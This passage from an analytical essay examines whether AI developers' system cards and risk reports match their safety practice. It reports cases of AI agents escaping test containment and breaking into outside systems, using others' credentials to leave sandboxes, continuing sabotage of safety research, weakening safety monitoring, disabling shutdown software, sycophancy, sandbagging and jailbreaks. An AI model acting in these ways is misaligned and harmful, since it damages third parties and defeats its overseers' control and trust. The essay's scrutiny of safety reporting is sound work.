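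The institute also criticised the timing of OpenAI's outside testing, which finished after broad use of the models inside the company had begun. It recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. A system card can describe such tests accurately and still mislead readers, who may assume that "before release" means before anyone used the model. Even so, the same panel gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment, partly for the range of outside testers it works with.

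### When outside testers support a developer's claims

Outside testers also confirm some of what developers report. For example, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly. This supports OpenAI's view that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. OpenAI's card for the model includes both this result and Apollo's findings that the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors and sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests of its knowledge.

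Irregular's results suggest that OpenAI didn't understate GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability. The model solved 86% of Irregular's network-attack challenges and 72% of its challenges on finding and exploiting software flaws. The older GPT-5.2-thinking solved 100% and 80%, though Irregular ran the two models with different software. In OpenAI's own simulated attacks, the new model did much better than the old one. If OpenAI had been trying to make the new model look harmless, it would have had reason to emphasise Irregular's results over its own.

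Outside evidence gives less support to one of OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. The company judged the risk from undiscovered universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on many different harmful requests) to be sufficiently low, partly because they would be challenging to find. But the UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited hacking requests. OpenAI's own hired attackers spent 1,375 hours and found six complete universal jailbreaks, although the more skilled groups were faster. OpenAI's overall conclusion may still be right, because it has other defences, such as monitoring accounts and banning users, but the difficulty of finding a jailbreak supports that conclusion less than the wording suggests.

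These outside results reached the public in a document that OpenAI wrote. METR publishes its own risk assessments of models from several developers. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. An assessment that the developer neither pays for nor writes up supports a claim more strongly than a summary in a system card does. But Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside work that relies on private information.

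### What document review cannot reach

A reviewer who reads only published documents can find a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results or a promised section that is missing, but not a test that the developer ran and left out. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI describes its account of the cyber safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, which also contains details that might help attackers. Outsiders can't tell whether the full report contains stronger evidence, more serious doubts or both.

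The dispute over the model's safeguards also depends partly on unpublished facts. An auditor who could interview staff and read internal messages might learn when OpenAI noticed the ambiguous wording, and whether anyone had applied the stricter reading before the release. The published text doesn't show whether employees had always understood the requirement in the way OpenAI now describes, which would make the company look careless in its drafting, or had adopted that reading only when the safeguards weren't ready, which would look much worse.

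Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

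An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend combining periodic reviews with automated monitoring. The people who wrote Anthropic's February risk report didn't know that the company's bioweapon classifiers were switched off, so reading the report more closely wouldn't have revealed the problem, but an automated check on whether the classifiers were running could have.

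## Fully documented releases later found wanting

When a model goes wrong after its developer has published a long report on it, there are three ways to interpret the failure. The report may have misled readers by omitting or playing down something the developer knew. It may have accurately described inadequate safety practices, with tests that were too narrow or safeguards that were too weak. Or the developer may have searched harder than its rivals and published a fault that they would have missed or not disclosed. Telling these apart usually requires knowing what the developer knew when it published the report and who found the fault.

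People study such cases only after something has gone wrong, so the cases are better evidence of what a full report can miss than of how often a failure follows a full report.

### GPT-4o and the sycophancy update

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and that August published its system card, which was a full report by the standards of 2024. Much of the card covered the model's new ability to listen and speak. More than 100 outside testers had looked for problems such as the model imitating a user's voice or identifying people by their voices. OpenAI also rated the model's risk for hacking, biological weapons, persuasion and autonomy, described assessments by METR and Apollo Research, and warned that users might grow emotionally attached to a model that sounded human.

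On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

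The 2024 system card had no test for sycophancy, and by April 2025 it described an old version of GPT-4o that behaved differently from the one in ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch.

OpenAI hadn't tested the April update for sycophancy either. It had run its usual automated tests and safety checks, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, and tried the update on a small number of users. The automated results looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but some staff felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the other results, and later called that the wrong decision.

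The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the model's answers, and people often prefer agreeable ones. The training had the same weakness. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which could teach the model to flatter them, and it believed this had weakened the signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. A larger trial would have repeated the error and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

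Users' complaints revealed the fault. Willison criticised OpenAI's short first public statement as thin. He much preferred the fuller account that followed, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's main lesson was that developers should test for personality problems in a model as they would for any other safety risk. The company's system card for GPT-5, published that August, included a test for sycophancy.

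OpenAI's practice was inadequate, because it lacked a test for a known problem and overrode the people who had noticed something, but nothing in this history suggests that the 2024 card was dishonest. OpenAI warned about emotional attachment in that card, yet acknowledged in 2025 that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its checks before release. A careful discussion of a risk in a system card is therefore weak evidence that anyone tests for that risk each time the model changes.

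### OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026

The attack that led California to sue OpenAI began in July as an internal test of hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model got past the test's containment and reached the public internet, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). They then broke into Hugging Face and into customers' environments on other AI infrastructure services. OpenAI later found that the models had affected more outside organisations than it had first reported.

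More incidents emerged over the following months. OpenAI's agents had made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers then found traces of agents on other sites. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with tasks. They had exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some about a problem in Iowa cancer statistics. They had also requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, exposing one person's access key in a public log.

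By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the most politically damaging case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

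OpenAI was publishing safety documentation throughout this period.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began editing the German wiki | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
| June | Breached the Medicare portal | System card for the GPT-5.6 preview |
| July | Escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face | System card for GPT-5.6; OpenAI's disclosure of the attack |
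| September | | System card for GPT-6 Astra; the wiki incident |
| October | | OpenAI's published cases reach 19 |

None of the three system cards included the risk tiers OpenAI had promised. The tier for loss of control was the most relevant to the incidents, but publishing it might not have helped much. A tier is a judgement about a model's general risk, and OpenAI could have assigned a reassuring one in good faith.

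System cards are also a poor place to look for this kind of failure because they describe models at release. The July attack happened during a test, and one of the two models involved had no card because OpenAI had not released it. The wiki edits began before the GPT-5.6 preview came out. A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had already alleged that OpenAI's protections for internal use fell short of the company's own framework. A customer comparing system cards would have learned little about whether OpenAI could contain the models it was still developing.

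Whether any of the cards misled readers depends on when OpenAI learned of each incident. If its staff knew about the Medicare breach when they published the GPT-5.6 card in July, readers could fairly complain that the card omitted something important. If they found out later, the failure was in monitoring. The public evidence is more specific about the wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and had kept quiet while it dealt with the criticism over Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) added that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, and it confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

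OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the wiki incident because it was similar to others it had already shared. It also said, correctly, that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to develop one. Nobody expects a company to announce every stray edit, but disclosing similar incidents lets readers see how often they happen. One escape might be bad luck, while 19 cases in a few months suggest a problem with how the company trains or contains its agents.

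The cases also varied widely in severity. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said it was reviewing the most harmful activity first and had found nothing else that matched the Hugging Face attack. Spam on a teacher's wiki and a breach of a government portal each count as one case, so the total is at best a rough guide to how serious the activity was.

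Outsiders could check these incidents only because the agents had left traces on other people's computers, such as in a wiki's public edit history. In October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported. Nobody outside the company could have found those cases, because the logs of a developer's own systems are private. The Astra card's warning about monitoring concerned the model's written reasoning, not tampering by agents.

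The July attack mainly shows inadequate practice, because the containment failed. The wiki incident is the strongest evidence here that a developer withheld something it knew, though it concerns a decision not to disclose rather than a false statement in a system card. OpenAI deserves credit for the later disclosures, but many came after journalists and researchers had shown there was more to find.

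### Claude Mythos 5 and the sandbox test

Anthropic leads both the FMTI comparison and the AI Safety Index, so its reports are a useful test of whether the best-rated developer has similar gaps. In June 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, to everyone else. The system card is more than 300 pages long. For its main test of the model's conduct, Anthropic used other AI models to run about 2,900 investigations that put Mythos 5 in situations where it might deceive, cause damage or help with misuse.

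In November, Anthropic published results from tests of several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the new Claude Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

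Neither the executive summary nor the table of contents of the June card mentions a sandbox-escape test. The closest measure was what Anthropic called unprompted boundary probing, defined as testing the limits of a sandbox, network or set of permissions without a task-related reason. Mythos 5 scored about the same on this as earlier Claude models, and scores for most behaviours of this sort were very low. An agent that borrows a password to finish its work has a task-related reason, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude much of what the November test seems to have counted.

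Anthropic did describe the behaviour, though. In one of the June investigations, Mythos 5 had to submit a change to some shared code, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access token, wrote in its reasoning that using it was "ethically questionable", and then used it. Readers of the card could therefore learn that Mythos 5 sometimes did this, but not that it would do so in more than a third of scenarios that gave it the opportunity.

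Both sets of results can be correct. Suppose that 2% of the 2,900 investigations, or 58, put the model behind a barrier that it could get past with someone else's credentials. If it did so in 39% of those, the audit would record about 23 cases, less than 1% of the total. A broad audit can therefore produce a low average for a model that behaves badly in one uncommon situation. The 39%, in turn, isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 broke out in ordinary use, because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose.

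Several other results in the June card should have worried an attentive reader:

- In simulated coding sessions, Mythos 5 was more prone to destructive actions than Claude Opus 4.8, and the damage tended to be wider. Anthropic called this an apparent regression, though it had flagged such behaviour in only 1–2% of sessions.
- The UK AI Security Institute started models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. It didn't start any sabotage itself in the institute's tests.
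- Andon Labs, which runs simulated businesses to test AI models, found that Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices. The model described the idea as unethical and illegal before pursuing it.

Anthropic's launch announcement was more reassuring, describing the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. This fairly summarised the automated audit but left out the targeted tests in which Mythos 5 did worse. The institute's results for the two models, 14% and 1%, were far apart, yet the announcement treated the models as alike. In this case the longer document was more candid, and a customer who read only the announcement would have missed the warnings.

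There is no sign that Anthropic had the 39% result in June and left it out. It may not have built the test yet. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that by November Anthropic's system card had a section on sandbox escapes. The June card is therefore best read as an accurate report of tests that missed something, and Anthropic's own later disclosure revealed how much they had missed.

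That disclosure harmed the company less than it might have. The poor figure for Mythos 5 made Mythos 5.2 look better, and news coverage focused on the improvement, as in Pogorelec's headline and that of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Anthropic had also released two newer versions by then, so anyone who had relied on Mythos 5 over the summer received the number too late to act on it. An earlier hint came in September, when Anthropic reported that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. The company rated that incident as low in severity.

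### Break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced three incidents of its own. During tests of hacking ability, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to review their own transcripts as Anthropic had done.

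Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had used an AI agent to search its transcripts for runs with internet access, but the search missed some, including this one. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. Before the disclosure, Rep. Casar's office had pressed the company to say whether the first three incidents were the only ones.

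The February risk report came out a month after the Opus 4.6 break-in and six months before anyone at the company knew about it, so it couldn't have included the incident. But the transcript already existed, and the company's mistake was not reading it. An outside evaluator's request for data led, more or less by accident, to the discovery of the incident, which Anthropic's own search had missed. This is some support for giving auditors access to a developer's records, even if the auditors find nothing themselves.

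On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and that the models in all these tests were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Those conditions make the incidents a poor guide to how Fable 5 behaves for the public, but a better one to how the underlying model behaves when it has a difficult goal and few restraints.

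The incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report. The company said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had changed the rating to reflect uncertainty, according to The Next Web. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK institute's incident when it published the report.

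These ratings had already caused some confusion. The executive summary of the Mythos 5 card originally described the alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section. Less than two months later, Anthropic's official rating was "low". Nobody outside the company could have detected a difference in practice between the two labels.

### What Anthropic's corrections reveal

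Anthropic lists its corrections at the front of its system cards, and most of them are minor. One day after publishing the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. It also updated its account of Eleos AI Research's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. In the Mythos 5 card, it corrected its description of how it had graded one benchmark. The card had described a grading change, but the runs that produced the published scores did not use it.

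Such slips show that long documents written quickly contain errors, but they have little to do with safety. A developer that corrected its cards silently would also appear more accurate than one that listed its corrections.

Other admissions are more revealing because no outsider could have forced them. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors didn't pose significant risks with that model, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. The August report also disclosed the eleven months in which classifiers were switched off, and revised the rating for February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded commentary, called that revision quiet. The revision appeared in a 186-page document, where few customers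 would come across it.

Zvi would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those described in the report, and he thought better of Anthropic after reading it. This is a reasonable way to read an admission, because a reader should think less of a developer only if its faults are worse than the reader had assumed. But this reading also depends on what the reader assumes about developers that admit nothing, and there is no good evidence on which to base that assumption.

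METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* clearly shows the detection effect: developers that search harder have more faults to report. METR had an AI agent search public documents for incidents of misbehaviour and kept the 24 that the documents described in enough detail. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the card for Mythos Preview, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post.

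Anthropic has by far the highest count, while Google, Meta and xAI have counts of zero. METR does not conclude that Anthropic's agents are the most dangerous or that the other three developers' agents never misbehave, and its method supports neither conclusion. METR excluded vaguely described incidents, so a developer could lower its count by writing less. The collection also predates most of OpenAI's 19 cases, which would have changed the proportions considerably.

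### Testimony from the people who wrote the reports

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Few people are better placed than the head of the reporting team to compare the documents with the practice. They see which test results arrive late, which sections other teams ask to have softened and which questions go unanswered, and none of this appears in the finished card. They also have a reason to believe that the reports are worthwhile, so harsh criticism from them carries more weight than the same criticism from a rival.

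However, a conscientious team could write accurate cards even in a company with a broken culture that takes too many risks, and the cards might then make the company as a whole look more careful to outsiders than it is. If that happened at OpenAI, the quality of the documents reflected the team that wrote them more than the organisation they described. The documents could then get worse after that team left, even if the company tested its models in the same way.

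Robinson's complaint resembles one Jan Leike made when he resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. He resigned a few days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o and about three months before it published the model's system card. Similar criticisms from two senior people, made more than two years apart, are harder to dismiss than criticism from one, and the employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki incident add a more specific example.

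All of these witnesses either left or spoke anonymously because they were unhappy. Employees who think the company handles safety well have little reason to resign or call a journalist, so the testimony would tend to be critical even at a careful developer. There is also some evidence for OpenAI's reply, since the company had shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September after it did badly in alignment tests. One such decision doesn't refute a complaint about culture, but it is an action rather than a promise, and the company gave up a product launch to take it.

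## Thinly documented releases, careful and careless

Some developers may test their models carefully but publish little about it. Outsiders can recognise them only if evidence of their testing comes out later. Some such evidence now exists for Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, which have all released models with thin or late reports.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat rival models on industry benchmarks, but didn't publish a model card. The company had promised at the White House in 2023, and again at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, to report on the safety of its most capable models. *Google breaks its promises*, an article published that week in the newsletter Transformer, argued that without a card nobody outside Google could know whether the company had done any safety tests.

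*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release. The tests included "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team carry out. A day later, according to TIME, a senior product director said the model card was missing because the release was "experimental". By then Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

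| Date in 2025 | What Google published |
|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, without a card |
| 16 April | A short card that listed kinds of tests but gave no dangerous-capability results |
| 28 April | A 17-page update with results from specific tests |
| June | A technical report with fuller results |

The five automated safety scores in Google's short *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (16 April 2025) are hard to interpret because Google reported each only as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the rate at which the model broke safety policies in text conversations fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google didn't give the starting rate, so this could be a fall from 4% to 0.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. Google named the model's main safety limitations as refusing too often and sounding "preachy".

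Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), described more worrying results. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels in Google DeepMind's safety framework, but it passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, which the company sets well below the critical level as an early warning. It solved 6 of 12 challenges at the level of an experienced security professional. Google responded by planning more frequent tests of hacking ability and speeding up its work on safeguards.

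Google therefore had a serious testing programme despite the missing card. It had thresholds, compared its results with them and acted when the model crossed one. But the technical report is weaker evidence about what Google had done by 25 March, because its results cover several versions of the model, the last from June. Google tested the March version for stealth and for awareness of its own situation, but doesn't say in its account of these tests whether it ran them before or after the release.

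Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the April card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he thought the missing results suggested Google hadn't finished its tests, though he also considered it possible that Google was holding back finished results until the full release.

Bankston's first explanation fits the outside tests. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after the release. The other outside groups mainly tested a preview version from 6 May, six weeks after the public first had access, and didn't test the final version. Either explanation remains possible for the internal tests.

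In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Google replied that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI", as part of its development process. Many readers would have taken this to mean that the institute had tested the model before release. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, which would have made the "experimental" label irrelevant.

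The missing card was a good reason to suspect that something important was still unpublished, but it gave little indication of what. Gemini 2.5 Pro was later the easiest of 13 models to hijack in a public competition, and Google hadn't mentioned hijacking in the April card.

### DeepSeek's tests

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed paper on it in *Nature* that September. The company added details about safety in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Outsiders might never have seen those details if DeepSeek had not submitted the paper to a journal.

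The safety section of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is long and in places unflattering. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English on topics such as discrimination, crime and self-harm, then combined them with jailbreak prompts from a collection of 2,232. DeepSeek tested R1 alone and with the filter it uses on its own service. The filter checks each user's message for suspicious keywords, and another DeepSeek model then reviews the flagged conversations against a list of rules.

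| System | Unsafe answers to ordinary test questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than either American model, largely because it refused 87% of them. Without the filter, R1 was by far the worst. DeepSeek recommended that other companies using R1 build a similar filter, but people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by September, and those copies didn't include one. The 85.9% figure, which was the relevant one for those users, was published eight months late.

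DeepSeek clearly could measure this weakness, but it is less clear whether it did so before releasing R1, because some of the comparison scores date from April 2025. The safety section also reports no tests of whether R1 could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack on its own or escape human control.

DeepSeek may have tested for some of those risks without saying so. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) relays a South China Morning Post story, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The story didn't establish what DeepSeek had tested or when, and attempts to get a comment from the company failed. Even if accurate, the story is only weak evidence of care, because a developer can run a poor evaluation or ignore the results of a good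 one.

Better evidence came in November 2026, when DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, to assess a version of its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the assessment found gains but that people could still get past the model's safeguards.

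A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar findings from a Chinese AI safety group. DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than its predecessors, but it could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

DeepSeek agreed in advance to the publication of results it couldn't change, which a company with a lot to hide would probably avoid doing. It still had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in the summer. But an assessment from late 2026 can't show how carefully the company tested R1 almost two years earlier.

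### Alibaba's incident

Alibaba hasn't published a safety framework either, and the AI Safety Index panel gave it an F for Risk Assessment. Yet reviewers thought it had properly handled an incident involving one of its AI agents in 2026. The Future of Life Institute also credits Alibaba with telling the public more than its peers do about how prone its models are to misalignment. Alibaba splits its safety work between the Qwen model team and the company's security team.

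A company's response to an incident is evidence of its safety practice, because responding requires people with the authority and skill to act. Alibaba's sparse model cards alone would have given a reader little reason to expect a good response. But the reviewers could judge only incidents they knew about, and the institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Alibaba.

Alibaba's practice is therefore plausibly better than its documents, at least in how it responds to problems. The evidence that it tests carefully before release is much less convincing, and the panel found little to credit there.

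### xAI and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and in late August TIME reported that the company had yet to release any safety report for the model. Google had at least described its tests in general terms within about a week of being criticised, and published a card after 22 days.

xAI published more over the following year, but the additions didn't reassure the Future of Life Institute. By July 2026 the company had a fuller safety framework and had released some dangerous-capability results. The institute still found "gaping holes" in those tests, which included nothing on whether the models could carry out AI research. Nor did it find any procedure that connected a breached threshold to a decision about release. A company with such a framework could discover that its model was dangerous and release it without breaking any rule of its own.

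The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so that finding depends partly on what the company chose to disclose. The reports of sexual images made with Grok, which reviewers cited when they gave xAI an F for Current Harms, don't depend on xAI's disclosures.

A reader who inferred from the missing Grok 4 card that xAI was careless would have been right, but partly by luck. A card might have covered biological weapons and hacking at length but left out image generation. It would then have made xAI look more careful without warning anyone about the harm that followed.

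Other documents were misleading. In December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with published safety policies, including xAI but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. The AI Safety Index panel later gave Alibaba a C− for Current Harms, DeepSeek a D− and xAI an F. Safety policies mostly concern catastrophic risks, so they were never likely to predict this kind of abuse well. But a customer who treated a published policy as a general sign of care would have wrongly ranked xAI above the other two.

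Missing reports were also too common in 2025 to distinguish careless developers from careful ones. OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It released GPT-4.1 with no safety report at all, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's first one. Refusing to use products from any company with a late, missing or very thin report would have ruled out Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI within a few months.

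### Models that developers decide not to release

System cards usually accompany released models, so the public record leaves out some of the most careful decisions a developer can make, which are decisions not to release a model. Suppose two companies each train ten models, and three of each company's models behave badly in tests. The careful company shelves those three and publishes seven system cards, while the careless company releases all ten models and publishes ten. Someone counting system cards would prefer the careless company, and neither company's cards would show the decisions that best distinguish the two.

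In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

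With no release, OpenAI had no reason to issue a system card, and its published cards from before and after September show no trace of the decision. The public learned of it because OpenAI is famous enough for a newspaper to investigate its cancelled products and because Jain was willing to discuss this one. If a smaller company shelved a model for the same reasons, outsiders might never know the model existed.

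A company deserves only limited credit for shelving a model. It could cite safety as its reason for cancelling a model that was too expensive or too weak to sell, and outsiders can't inspect the tests. Employees may also still be able to use a shelved model.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should report on the models they use internally for important work such as AI research, whether or not they sell them. The reports would cover what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and how the models score in tests for misalignment. A developer would then have to describe a model it shelved but kept using for research, though it still wouldn't have to report on one it shelved and stopped using.

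A developer can publish results for a model that isn't on sale. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including evidence of a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it.

### Reasons a careful developer might stay quiet

Charnock and colleagues also discuss the risks of disclosure. They write about internal models, but most of the same concerns apply to released ones.

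Security is the easiest reason for withholding information to defend. A precise account of a company's safeguards could help an attacker get past them, and could even help a misaligned model if the account ended up in its training data. But this is a reason to withhold details, and many thin reports leave out much more. Google eventually published its model's hacking scores without explaining how to hack. DeepSeek published the full instructions that its safety filter follows, which are surely more useful to an attacker than knowing that the company had tested for biological risks. If DeepSeek did run such tests, security is unlikely to be the only reason it didn't mention them.

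Another concern is that details of how a company divides its computing power, or which models it used to build others, can reveal its research strategy to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rough summaries, or waiting until the information is less sensitive. Competition may explain some of Google's delay, but it doesn't explain the contents of the April card very well. The card compared Gemini's capabilities with those of five rival models on a dozen benchmarks, but left out Gemini's results in tests for dangerous capabilities.

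Competition can also delay a report because staff are in a hurry. Google wrote that it wanted to get the model to more people "asap". A company in such a hurry may finish its tests and write the report later, in which case the delay is harmless. But it could instead shorten the tests, and readers can't tell from a late report which it did.

Legal exposure gives careful developers a reason to be cautious about what they publish. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits claiming that chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged people who later killed themselves. A developer that tests for this behaviour, finds it and publishes the result gives the families' lawyers proof that it knew, while a developer that never ran the test has no such result to publish. However, a developer that found the problem and did nothing has even more reason to keep quiet,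 so readers can't assume that a company that stays silent for fear of lawsuits is a careful one.

Some developers can also say they report to governments instead of the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to share with their home governments details too sensitive to publish. A developer that publishes little might therefore still report fully to a government.

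Reporting to a government is easier to check than the other explanations, because a company can say whether it has reported without revealing what it sent. But when Nolan and Kahn asked Google in April 2025 whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British or American government institutes for testing, the company didn't answer the question in its statement. It confirmed the British institute's involvement only in August.

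Experts cited by Chang and Hsiao say that the Chinese authorities are alert to AI risks, and that Chinese companies keep quiet to avoid damaging confidence in their products. A model that looks risky may struggle to win over regulators and investors. American companies, however, can use risk reports to help raise money. If this is right, a Chinese and an American developer could test equally well but publish very different amounts, so readers would need to compare each company with others in its own country.

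But the same pressures would also keep a Chinese developer with bad results from publishing them. And the usefulness of a private filing depends on what the regulator asks. The Future of Life Institute believes Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai leave extreme risks entirely to government guidance, which it calls "complete passivity".

Charnock and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to remove the concern that disclosing bad practices can damage a company's reputation. Of the reasons for silence, this one applies most strongly to careless developers.

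### What the survey adds

The Future of Life Institute designed its survey to give companies another way to describe safety practices they haven't published. Its questions cover whistleblowing, external testing before release, models used inside the company, and safety teams.

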